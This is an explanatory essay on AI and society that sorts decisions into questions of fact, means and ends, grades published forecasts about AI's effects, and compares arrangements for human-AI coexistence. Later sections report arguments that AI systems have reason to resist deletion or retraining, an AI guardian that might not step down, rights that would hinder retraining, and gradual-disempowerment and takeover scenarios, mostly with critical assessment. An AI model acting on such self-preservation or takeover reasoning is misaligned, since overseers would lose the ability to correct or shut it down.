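Most decisions combine several questions, and AI can be well placed to answer only some of them. Sorting the questions into three kinds helps to show which ones.

| Kind of question | Example from the city's budget | Who should settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: what is true, or what will happen? | How many deaths would new road crossings prevent? | Whoever has the best record on such questions |
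| Means: what best achieves the agreed aims within agreed limits? | Which ten junctions should get the crossings? | AI, if people check that the limits cover everything they care about |
| Ends: what matters, how much, and who may bear the cost? | Should the city pay for crossings or for heating grants? | Residents or their representatives |

A disagreement between two people is about facts or means if it would disappear once they agreed about everything that would happen under each option. A better forecast could settle it. If they would still disagree, their dispute is about ends. Someone who asks an AI system "What is the best budget?" hands over questions about facts, means and ends all at once, often without noticing.

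Questions of fact can be hard to separate from questions of value, and the choice of units is one of several examples. Suppose crossings would prevent two deaths a year among people with an average of 50 years left to live, and heating grants for the elderly would prevent five among people with 8 years left. The grants would save more lives (five against two), but the crossings would save more years of life (100 against 40). Which option "saves more" depends on the unit, which a programmer may have chosen.

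Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask what would be wrong with leaving such choices to experts. They think the more promising objection is that the experts' values might illegitimately coerce people, though they say its supporters would first have to show that an AI system's values can coerce its users. Whether a chatbot's values can do so is debatable, but a city budget clearly coerces residents, since those who refuse to pay for it can end up in court.

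A council can't set its goals once and leave the rest to an AI system, because some means are wrong in themselves and councillors may revise their goals once they learn what those goals cost. The cheapest way to shorten a clinic's waiting list may be to make appointments so hard to book that sick people give up. A system could propose this without exceeding its limits if nobody had thought to forbid it, so councillors have to look at how it would reach their targets. And a council that promised to end all road deaths might reconsider on learning that preventing the last one would cost $40 million.

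Even a plain warning can contain a value judgment. Suppose the system estimates that a bridge has a 2% chance of failing this year. Whether to close it depends on how the city council weighs a possible collapse against a year of long detours for ambulances and everyone else. If the system reports only that the bridge is "unsafe", it has already made that judgment, so the council should ask for the probability.

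## How to test predictions about the society that follows

If an AI system gives each of several hundred bridges a 2% chance of failing, a city can eventually check whether about 2% of them fail. Predictions about what AI will do to a whole society are harder to check, because many have no date and some describe conditions that have never existed. Four questions help:

- By what mechanism would better AI bring about the change?
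- Must AI surpass people in one field, in many or in nearly all?
- When should the change show?
- What would count against the prediction?

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because programs would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. He reasoned that hospitals would have no use for people who read scans less well than a program. This reasoning required programs to surpass people in only one field, and continued demand for radiologists would count against it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a scorecard of prominent predictions, lists this prediction as missed, and in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Programs had become much better at reading scans, so the main mistake was in his reasoning about demand for radiologists.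 Someone who knew nothing about neural networks could have found that mistake in 2016 by asking what else radiologists do.

### Answers that nobody can explain

In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), the former American secretary of state Henry Kissinger asked what would happen to people if AI surpassed their ability to explain things. He mostly asked questions, so a reader has to turn them into a prediction. A fair version is that people will act on AI's answers in more and more fields without knowing why the answers are right, until societies can no longer interpret their world "in terms that are meaningful to them". Kissinger gave no date for this. (He did expect driverless cars to be common within a decade, which gives that forecast until 2028.)

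The first half of the prediction requires AI to surpass people in only one field, and it has already come true. Biologists rely on AlphaFold's protein shapes, and number theorists began using the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem before anyone understood the proof. People relied on aspirin in the same way before they could explain how it worked. It would be new, however, for the delay between using an answer and explaining it to grow until people gave up on explaining. Researchers could measure that delay for important results. The Riemann proof is early evidence against Kissinger, since mathematicians had a much shorter version and a partial guide within two weeks. Kissinger also wondered whether people could learn the moves that AlphaGo had discovered, and Go professionals have since learned a good deal from such programs.

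Mathematics and Go are favourable cases, however, because many people in both fields badly want to know why. Few people are as curious about a program that sets insurance premiums, so its decisions might stay unexplained for years even if an expert could work them out in a month.

Part of Kissinger's mechanism is also out of date. He imagined a driverless car that had learned how to act but not how to explain its actions. Language models now produce an explanation for anything on request, though it may not match how they reached the answer. A society could therefore stop understanding how decisions are made while most people feel well informed, which would be harder to notice than the lack of explanations Kissinger feared.

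### A century of change in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a more definite forecast, arguing that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Societies would then have to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, for example about new weapons or whether digital beings deserve moral consideration. Forethought's summary of the paper says that a century's progress in ten years is likely even on conservative assumptions, and that it may well begin before 2030.

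The forecast relies on growth in the amount of thinking that AI does, which Forethought puts at more than twentyfold a year. If AI now contributes 1% as much research effort as people do, at that rate it would contribute 20% as much after one year, four times as much after two and 80 times as much after three. Starting from a twentieth of 1% would delay this by only a year. The announcement of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that the forecast doesn't require AI to improve itself or computing power to keep growing. It does require AI to "meaningfully" substitute for human researchers across many fields, since a century of progress includes medicine and energy as well as software.

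More research effort doesn't speed up everything that progress depends on. Making a century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speed-up, which is possible only if the steps AI can't accelerate take up no more than a tenth of the time the work takes now. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, five of them in clinical trials. If AI made everything except the trials instant, each drug would still take five years, which is only twice as fast.

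MacAskill and Moorhouse could reply that society can run more trials at once. With enough patients and money, ten times as many drugs could reach the market each year, even though each took five years. That works for drugs that don't depend on one another. But if each generation of drugs builds on the trial results of the last, a decade at the new pace would produce only two generations, compared with ten in a century at the old pace.

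Mathematics has none of these delays, so the results of 2026 show how fast a field can move without them. They give much weaker support to the forecast for medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse will have been wrong about the date if AI has not replaced most researchers by 2035. If it has, but medicine and energy still advance at about their old pace, they will have been wrong to expect that replacing researchers would speed up those fields.

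### Life without needed work

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher is hopeful about a society in which machines do all the necessary work and everyone has enough to live on. He thinks most jobs are bad for the people who do them, because employers control so much of their time and many jobs are insecure. He is more worried about what happens outside employment. He thinks achievement partly depends on making a difference to the world, and people will make little difference if machines also find the cures and solve the social problems.

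He considers whether people could keep up by merging with machines, but he prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people devote themselves to games and other pursuits with goals they set themselves. He borrows from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who described playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. For example, climbing a mountain is a real achievement even if the climber could have reached the summit by helicopter.

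Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) takes the idea further. If nobody has to work for a living, people can still exercise to stay fit, study to learn things and look after their children. But with sufficiently advanced technology, a pill might keep them fit, a device might give them the knowledge, and a robot might be a better parent. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy, and it would remove much of the point of what people now plan to do when they retire. He thinks much would remain, including pleasure, rich experience, activities worth doing for their own sake and purposes that people adopt deliberately. Some purposes would also come from other people, such as a friend who wants a birthday poem written by you, even if a machine could write a better one.

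Whether such a life would feel empty probably depends on what a person was getting from the work. A mathematician may have believed that people needed her to prove a theorem, whereas a climber never thought anyone needed her to reach the summit. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote in September 2026 that he doesn't expect to prove another theorem that people need him to prove. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes him and describes a talk that Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for Axiom Math, gave at Berkeley two days after OpenAI announced its proof about fluids. Ono told about 150 students and staff that they might be entering a profession that would soon not exist. They were angry and interrupted every slide with questions.

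This is weak evidence of lost purpose because the students in that room also stood to lose their income, and Danaher's argument assumes that everyone's income is secure. Aaronson's remark is better evidence because he is an established professor, though he is one person writing soon after the news. Lee Sedol could have kept earning money from Go, but he retired in 2019 and said that AI was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Many other professionals kept playing.

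Research on unemployment gives Danaher some support. In *Changing Identity* (2014), the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used German survey data to follow people who went straight from long unemployment into retirement. They became markedly more satisfied with their lives, although they still had no work. Some of the misery of unemployment seems to come from failing to do what others expect, and that expectation might fade if nobody had to work. But retired people can look back on decades in which others needed them.

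A better test would follow mathematicians with secure jobs for five years and compare them with scholars in fields where AI still lags. If the mathematicians were still much less satisfied by the end, that would count against Danaher's optimism. We would learn little from this about deep redundancy, which requires AI to surpass people at nearly everything, including raising their own children. And no survey could show whether a contented life was also a good one, since in the world Bostrom describes, a drug could make people content.

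### Losing the ability, or losing the leverage

The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries that people in a comfortable world would stop learning how to run their civilisation. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years passing on what they know, which they had to do to keep civilisation working. Once machines can run it, each generation has less practical reason to learn how, and people may become too dependent to take back control. Russell calls this enfeeblement. The knowledge-collapse model describes a similar loss of incentive, and studies of deskilling can test for it in one field at a time. For a whole civilisation to become enfeebled, however, AI would have to take over nearly every field, and the change would take at least a generation. People who keep learning things they no longer need, as chess players do, are evidence against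 the prediction.

Even a highly skilled population could lose control if nobody in power needed its skills. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power.

1. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders.
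2. AI becomes better or cheaper at most of this work. Companies that keep their human staff lose business to those that don't, and governments fear falling behind their rivals.
3. Less of the economy's income goes to workers, who then have less to spend. Governments come to rely on taxing AI profits.
4. A government in this position loses little by ignoring its citizens. It can police them with machines, which don't refuse orders as soldiers sometimes do.
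5. Companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation, which weakens people further.
6. Elections may continue, but people can no longer command resources or change what happens.

Suppose a government spends $100 million on schools and later collects $150 million in extra tax because the pupils earn more. If AI does the work those pupils would have done, the schools bring in no extra tax, and the government loses that reason to provide them. Voters may still want good schools, so the argument depends on whether votes alone are enough, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. They also think that taxing AI to pay everyone an income, an obvious remedy, would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

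The full prediction depends on AI surpassing people at nearly all economically important work, but its fourth step has a precedent. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) examined data going back to 1800 and found that countries didn't generally become more authoritarian as they came to rely on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hold back democracy after about 1980, once governments had taken most of the profits from foreign companies. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If this record is a guide, much depends on who receives the income and how strong a country's institutions already are, so gradual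 disempowerment looks like a serious risk but not an automatic result.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the machines. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments could tax anything that AI systems earned for themselves. The essay argues that a few people are more likely to end up with nearly all the power, because the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would have the motive and the means to prevent their own downfall. It estimates that everyone losing power, even though AI systems do what their developers want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

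This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but to people who own little, the two outcomes might feel much the same. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it, and a state that doesn't need most of its citizens has less reason to protect their savings. The difference matters more for deciding what to do. Spreading ownership of AI widely would help against concentrated power, but it might not stop competition from displacing the owners too.

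The essay also argues that handing decisions to AI could increase people's control, if the AI understands what they want and gets it for them. A client who hires an excellent lawyer doesn't lose control of her case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly distinguishes temporary delegation from permanent disempowerment, which requires both that people lose meaningful influence and that they have no realistic way to restore it. The client can replace her lawyer, but a city that has laid off its budget staff may be unable to stop using its AI system.

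Other critics think that people would fight back. The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) complains in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out public resistance and conflict. This is somewhat unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, though they expect companies and governments to weaken it. But Jedlička is right that the outcome depends on how strong the resistance is. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found 73% at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These polls show that resistance could find wide support, but not that people would pay more for goods made without AI or vote on the issue when it competed with taxes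 and housing.

Jedlička also points out that beliefs about the future can change it, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Predictions of disempowerment could have the opposite effect, since people who heed the warning may prevent the outcome and make the prediction look false. A fair reading of *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore "this will happen unless people prevent it", and the absence of disaster in 2040 wouldn't refute that claim.

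It is better to test the steps along the way. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major company decisions AI makes, how complex laws become and how much of national income goes to workers. In the United States, workers' share has stayed near 60% for over a century. If it fell to 30% somewhere and government policy still followed voters' wishes as closely as before, that would be evidence against the mechanism they propose.

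### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much more continuity. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades. A review in Jotwell explains the three stages of this process. A better language model is an invention, turning it into a useful tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion is slow because people have to change how they work. Factories began to use electric motors in the 1880s, for example, but gained little for about forty years, until owners redesigned the factories around electric power. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products, and says that testing a model doesn't show whether the product is useful.

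Since then the two have mostly clarified and extended their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they find it strange that interest in the essay grew after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, since one product should hardly change anyone's view of the next few decades. According to a notice from the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they also co-wrote a paper that proposes measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. This distinction helps them explain more exactly why adoption is slow, since a company may reject an agent that is right 95% of the time if nobody can tell which 5% of its answers will be wrong.

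Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that rival worldviews can each seem obviously true to those who hold them, which makes it hard to say what would count against their own. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* makes the related complaint that "normal" seems the wrong word if the view allows for systems that can replace people in much of what they do within a few decades. The label matters less than the pace of change, for which one can propose a test. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about diffusion if output per worker in rich countries grew by 5% a year for several years before 2035, or if most hospitals and courts handed their main decisions to AI within two or three years of AI becoming able to make them.

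They also made at least one prediction about ability, which is easier to check. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events such as elections. In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human performance on standard forecasting questions. The prediction may survive for now, because equalling people is not meaningfully outperforming them, but it looks much weaker than in 2025. Alexander adds that nobody yet knows how well AI handles conditional questions, meaning questions about how one event would affect the chance of another. Most of the predictions about AI and society are conditional in this way.

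### Fast models and a slow economy

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI's abilities should advance faster than its effects on society, and so far they have. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI's progress most.

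| Subject of the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
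| Combined annual rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in late 2024: about 2054 | 2026 |

Most forecasters, Todd included, also expected no large effects on national output or employment by now, and they were right.

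Another scorecard, AI Forecast Ledger, looks less favourable to the optimists. It had settled five predictions by August 2026, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The misses include Hinton's prediction about radiologists and a forecast that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025. The Ledger collects the boldest public claims, whereas Todd relies largely on numerical forecasts from panels. Todd thinks that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen. He regards such delays as small errors, but the Ledger would record them as misses.

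The grading of the scenario *AI 2027* shows how to score a forecast without treating every delay as a failure. The scenario described how AI might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed, and later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, changes that the scenario fits into twelve months would take about eighteen. They were grading their own work, and the range of 70% to 90% that Todd quotes isn't an independent check either, because it comes from their project's blog.

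Figures on national output need careful interpretation. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate how data centre construction has affected GDP, the value of everything a country produces. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. But most of the equipment came from abroad, so the building boom raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when the accompanying stock market boom is included.

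These estimates measure the effect of building data centres and of rising share prices, and would be about the same whatever the data centres were used for. Furman deliberately leaves out any gain from workers who get more done with AI, which he calls debatable and not large so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, came to a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, which they mostly finished in June. They found that most firms used AI little or not at all, and that the recent rise in American productivity growth probably began for reasons other than AI. They also think that most of the change is still to come.

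A small effect on output doesn't show that AI is weak, because AI could be far better than people at the few tasks it helps with. Suppose AI helps with 5.7% of work tasks, as it did at the end of 2025, all tasks take equally long, and AI cuts the time for those it helps with by a third. It then saves 1.9% of working time. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT's release, that is about 0.6% a year, which economists would struggle to separate from other influences on productivity.

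The evidence of 2026 can therefore test claims about abilities and the early pace of adoption. It can't test deep redundancy, civilisation-wide enfeeblement or gradual disempowerment, because all three depend on AI surpassing people in nearly every field. Kulveit and colleagues have no more reason than Narayanan and Kapoor to expect a large effect on GDP this year. But Todd's results are evidence about when AI might reach near-total superiority. The same kinds of expert who put it many decades away greatly underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics, so people who rely on their forecasts should probably expect it sooner.

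We could test the two views against each other in a country where AI companies provided most of the government's revenue and few people earned much from work. If voters there could still remove a government and make the next one raise their incomes, then how well a government serves its people would depend less on how much it needs them than Kulveit and colleagues believe.

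## How to compare forms of human-AI coexistence

In a country where AI did most of the work, elections would settle only part of how people and machines lived together. Lawmakers would also have to decide who owns the systems, who may switch them off and whether the systems can own anything themselves. Coexistence means a lasting arrangement in which people live and work alongside AI systems that surpass them in some or most fields. Four questions make the proposals for it easier to compare:

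- Who sets the goals?
- Can people check decisions and reverse them?
- Who receives the gains?
- What keeps the arrangement stable as AI improves?

The last is the hardest to answer, because an arrangement that works today may depend on people still being better than AI at something.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goals | Can people check and reverse? | Who gains | What keeps it stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
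| Tool | Owners and users | Yes, while they can control the system | Mostly owners, unless taxes spread the gains | Human control |
| Partnership | People | Yes, while they can judge the work | Whoever employs the pair | People still have something to add |
| Separate spheres | People, within their own sphere | Only within it | People keep the activity, but need income from elsewhere | Outsiders leave the sphere alone |
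| Guardianship | AI, following its founding aims | Only if the guardian lets them | Everyone, if the guardian is good | The guardian's power |
| Legal coexistence | People and AI systems each set their own | Partly, through the courts | Both sides of each bargain | Both expect more from trade than from conflict |

### AI as a tool

The law currently treats AI as a tool. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, describes AI systems as property, with makers responsible for the harm the systems cause and users responsible for misuse. He thinks any state could make an AI system a legal person, as states already do with companies, but that none should yet. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which would own nothing and so could not pay damages.

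Human direction may become a formality as AI improves. Chesterman concedes that licences, liability and penalties work only if a state can enforce them, and that a superintelligence might evade them all. People could avoid this by not building such a system. He lists a ban on self-aware or self-replicating machines among the options but doubts that lawmakers could define the forbidden machines precisely or stop developers from moving abroad. For systems that their owners can still switch off, a milder option would be to let them trade or manage deliveries on someone's behalf but never in their own name, so that a person or company always remained liable.

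### Partnership as a passing stage

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) compared people and computers to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. In 1957 he kept notes on his working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to take over this work while people set the goals, proposed hypotheses and judged the results.

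Licklider said people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he expected machines to eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily important thinking on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he said the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He thought those years should be the most creative in history. In chess, people could improve on a strong engine for less than two decades.

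Some recent writers treat partnership as permanent. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, regard a person and an AI system as a single thinking unit in which the person remains responsible for goals, values and context. They worry about "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over their judgment without reflection. They want systems to justify their answers, signal doubt and draw on varied sources.

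But if AI becomes better at the tasks reserved for people, the reason for reserving them seems to disappear. People should arguably still choose the goals, because they have to live with the results whether or not they choose well. That argument doesn't cover proposing hypotheses or judging results, which Licklider also gave to people. A partnership in which the person only says what she wants is more like a client's relationship with her architect.

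*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes keeping the partnership between people and AI fair through institutions that let people contest and reverse decisions and that share out the gains. In the paper's simulations, too little governance let one side dominate, while too much stifled development. Because the equations already penalised conflict and treated governance as stabilising, these results show that the proposal is consistent, but not that a real society would behave this way.

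### Separate spheres

People could instead keep some activities for themselves, however well machines can do them. Human chess tournaments ban engines, and marathons don't allow motorcycles. The physicist Max Tegmark imagined a physical separation in *Life 3.0* (2017), in which some land belongs to machines, some is mixed and some is for people only.

The people in a human-only zone would still need food, electricity and protection, and they might have little to offer in return. If machines or their owners wanted the land, a rule against machines wouldn't keep them out. Small communities such as the Amish do sometimes survive within a much more powerful society, but the Amish sell goods to their neighbours and rely on American courts. In 1972, for example, the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Separate spheres therefore depend on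 some arrangement outside them, such as human control of AI or enforceable property rights.

### Guardianship by AI

Tegmark also describes a "benevolent dictator", an AI that runs society under strict rules. Most people in this scenario welcome it because they live well. In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more limited guardian, a "nanny" that would protect humanity from dangerous technology and give up control within 200 years.

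A guardian might share the gains more fairly than any government has. That could matter far more to a family starving under a corrupt regime than a vote that changes nothing. But nobody could correct the guardian if its founding aims were wrong. Suppose the leaders of 1850 had built one and given it their own values. It might have run excellent hospitals while keeping women from voting, and no reform movement could have replaced it.

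The designers of an AI guardian could require it to step down if people voted against it. But if the guardian controls the police and counts the votes, people have to trust that it will obey the result. If people keep enough independent power to remove it, it is closer to a very able civil servant than a guardian. A human guardian's authority over a child usually ends when the child grows up, whereas people might fall further behind an AI guardian every year.

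### Rights as a way to keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law should give advanced AI systems some of the rights that companies have. Their argument concerns human survival and doesn't depend on whether AI has feelings. They consider systems that can plan, have some power and have goals that differ from people's. An owner can legally delete or retrain such a system, so the system has a reason to resist, and people who expect resistance have a reason to act first.

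They illustrate this with a game. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side scores more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would have scored more if neither had. A treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it.

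Courts can enforce small bargains, however. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. Suppose each exchange is worth 3 points to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have gained by attacking. To make such bargains possible, Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They would not give AI systems the right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private, because these rights could quickly make people less safe.

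The calculation leaves out the chance that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally just mean more exchanges, but this holds only up to a point. If each exchange has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the last, the two sides can expect 1,000 exchanges, worth 3,000 points to each. Attacking a peaceful partner is worth more, at 5,000 points. Trade is worth more than attacking only if the chance of its ending is below 0.06% per exchange. The points are invented, but the example shows that both sides have to expect trade to last. If people might soon repeal the rights, or an AI system might soon stop needing people, the other side would have a reason to attack early.

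Whether AI continues to need people depends partly on which resources it lacks. If it lacks computer chips, it may gain by paying people to maintain its machines, because people don't need those chips to live. If it lacks energy, people compete with it for that energy, and their work may be worth less to it than the energy needed to keep them alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade doesn't protect people from an AI system that can win a conflict with little loss and has no use for human work.

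Critics worry that owning property would make dangerous AI systems more powerful. Salib and Goldstein reply that weak systems could do little with it, while the most powerful could overwhelm people without it. Only systems in between would be affected, and in their model those systems would attack anyway if they had no rights. Rights could therefore at worst delay the conflict. This argument is convincing only if conflict is that likely. Giving money to a system that would have accepted being switched off adds a danger without preventing a conflict. Salib and Goldstein would reduce the danger by attaching duties to the rights, such as disclosing how the system uses its computing power. A system with property can also be fined.

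Rights might also make it harder to switch a system off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that a fair procedure could still allow a shutdown, since courts already balance rights against each other and fair procedures can limit a person's rights. How well this works depends on which rights the system has. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems inalienable ownership of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing power they need to exist. This would make it very hard for people to retrain a system that had gone wrong. The paper argues that even a superintelligence would have reason to keep to a contract on these terms, partly because the contract would protect AI systems from one another. But that protection may only give them a reason to want laws among themselves.

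### Votes and money for minds that can be copied

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2021) considers what would happen if some AI systems had moral claims as strong as ours, or stronger. Familiar ideas of equality would then quickly cause problems, because software can be copied.

Suppose a country pays each of its 100,000 residents a basic income of $10,000 a year, at a cost of $1 billion. Someone then creates 9.9 million digital minds with an equal claim. The same budget now provides $100 each, which may keep a digital mind running for a year but would feed a person for only a couple of weeks. With one vote each, the digital minds would also have 99% of the votes, so they could change the payments or the property laws. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who creates a new mind might first have to set aside enough money to support it, and that copies of the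 same mind might have to share one vote. They argue that we would accept similar limits on people if people could have a baby every few minutes.

One suggested compromise would give digital minds 99.99% of resources and people 0.01%. Someone who cared only about total welfare would then have nearly everything she wanted. People could still be very rich, because digital minds might make the economy vastly larger, but how rich would depend on how much it grew. If the economy became 10,000 times as large as today's, 0.01% of it would equal everything people have now. If it became only 100 times as large, people would have lost 99% of their wealth.

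*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse claims about individuals with claims about groups. They define a "super-beneficiary" as an individual that gets more well-being from resources than any human can, but then count the ease of making many digital minds as a reason to expect super-beneficiaries. A million ordinary digital minds may together outweigh one person, but so would a million people, and we wouldn't call each of them superior for that reason.

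The harder problem is how people could keep their 0.01% once digital minds outnumbered and outpaced them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They answer the objection that manufacturing consent is wrong by arguing that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default. This shows that choosing its preferences isn't wrong in itself. But a particular choice can still be wrong, just as a parent who has to choose a child's school can choose badly by picking one that trains obedient servants.

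### Do AI systems have interests that count?

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, which took effect on 12 November. Business Standard's report *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) explains that the ban covers only extreme cases and that users may still lose their temper, write dark fiction or do research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake.

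Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", as TechSpot reported in December. He reasons that models will become very hard to control if companies tell them in training that their welfare matters.

Suleyman's argument about control could be right even if AI does suffer, and researchers could test it. They could train two copies of a model, teaching only one that its welfare matters, and compare how often each resists being shut down. If the copy taught this resisted more often, that would be a good reason not to train models that way. It would be a weaker reason to drop Anthropic's ban, which restricts what users do and doesn't have to be part of training.

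No comparable test can settle whether a model suffers. Chesterman thinks no current system shows evidence of consciousness, and that treating fluent speech as evidence would be like giving a parrot legal rights for its eloquence. But the lack of good evidence leaves some uncertainty, and a ban on extreme cruelty would barely restrict users, so the ban is reasonable even if the chance of suffering is small. The same reasoning gives much weaker support to a right not to be deleted, because that right could prevent people from controlling a dangerous system.

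*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes setting aside the question of whether AI can suffer. It predicts that people will quarrel over machines that seem needy or affectionate, and proposes judging protections for AI by whether they settle those quarrels. This approach would help a family whose members disagree about deleting a dead grandmother's chatbot. But if the chatbot could suffer, a settlement that satisfied every relative might still be cruel to it.

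### The Copernican view

Klowden and Tao ask how people should think of themselves if AI comes to match or surpass experts at everything. They reject three responses.

One form of coexistence is to treat each field as pure technique. A mathematician would manipulate symbols according to rules, and an artist would deliver what a client ordered, so it wouldn't matter whether a person or a machine did the work. Klowden and Tao object that this view doesn't help teachers motivate students or researchers choose what to study.

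Another response is to insist that human thought has something no machine can have, however well it performs. They think people who say this will have to defend a shrinking list of abilities, and will judge machines more harshly than people for faults both have, such as sometimes getting the right answer by rote.

The last option is to accept that AI will replace all human thinking and leave people free for leisure. They object that this risks the loss of control that Russell calls enfeeblement.

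Klowden and Tao prefer a "Copernican" view, in which human intelligence could be one kind among several and people could still care most about human concerns. Astronomers learned that the Earth is one planet among many and not at the centre of the universe, yet people still care more about it than about Mars.

On this view, a university can teach people mathematics because understanding it is good for them, without first proving that they have some ability AI lacks. The view also suggests judging people and machines by the same standards, and using AI to learn what is peculiar about the way people think.

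The planet analogy is less useful for answering the four questions. Planets stay far apart, while people and AI systems draw on the same electricity and may compete for the same work. We can know that neither is at the centre and still not know which of them should run the power station. Klowden and Tao also say that other planets would matter to their own inhabitants, but Anthropic and Suleyman disagree about whether anyone "inhabits" an AI system.

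### Chess since 1997

Klowden and Tao's main precedent for living alongside superior machines is chess, which has flourished since Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Chess.com passed 100 million accounts in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Some people have several accounts and many rarely play, but participation has clearly not collapsed.

Chess players train with engines, which has made them better prepared and sometimes harder to beat. In the 2018 world championship, Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve of their regular games, which had never happened in a title match. Many players blamed memorised computer analysis for dull openings. Some now prefer a version of chess in which the back-row pieces start in one of 960 arrangements, because nobody can memorise good openings for all of them.

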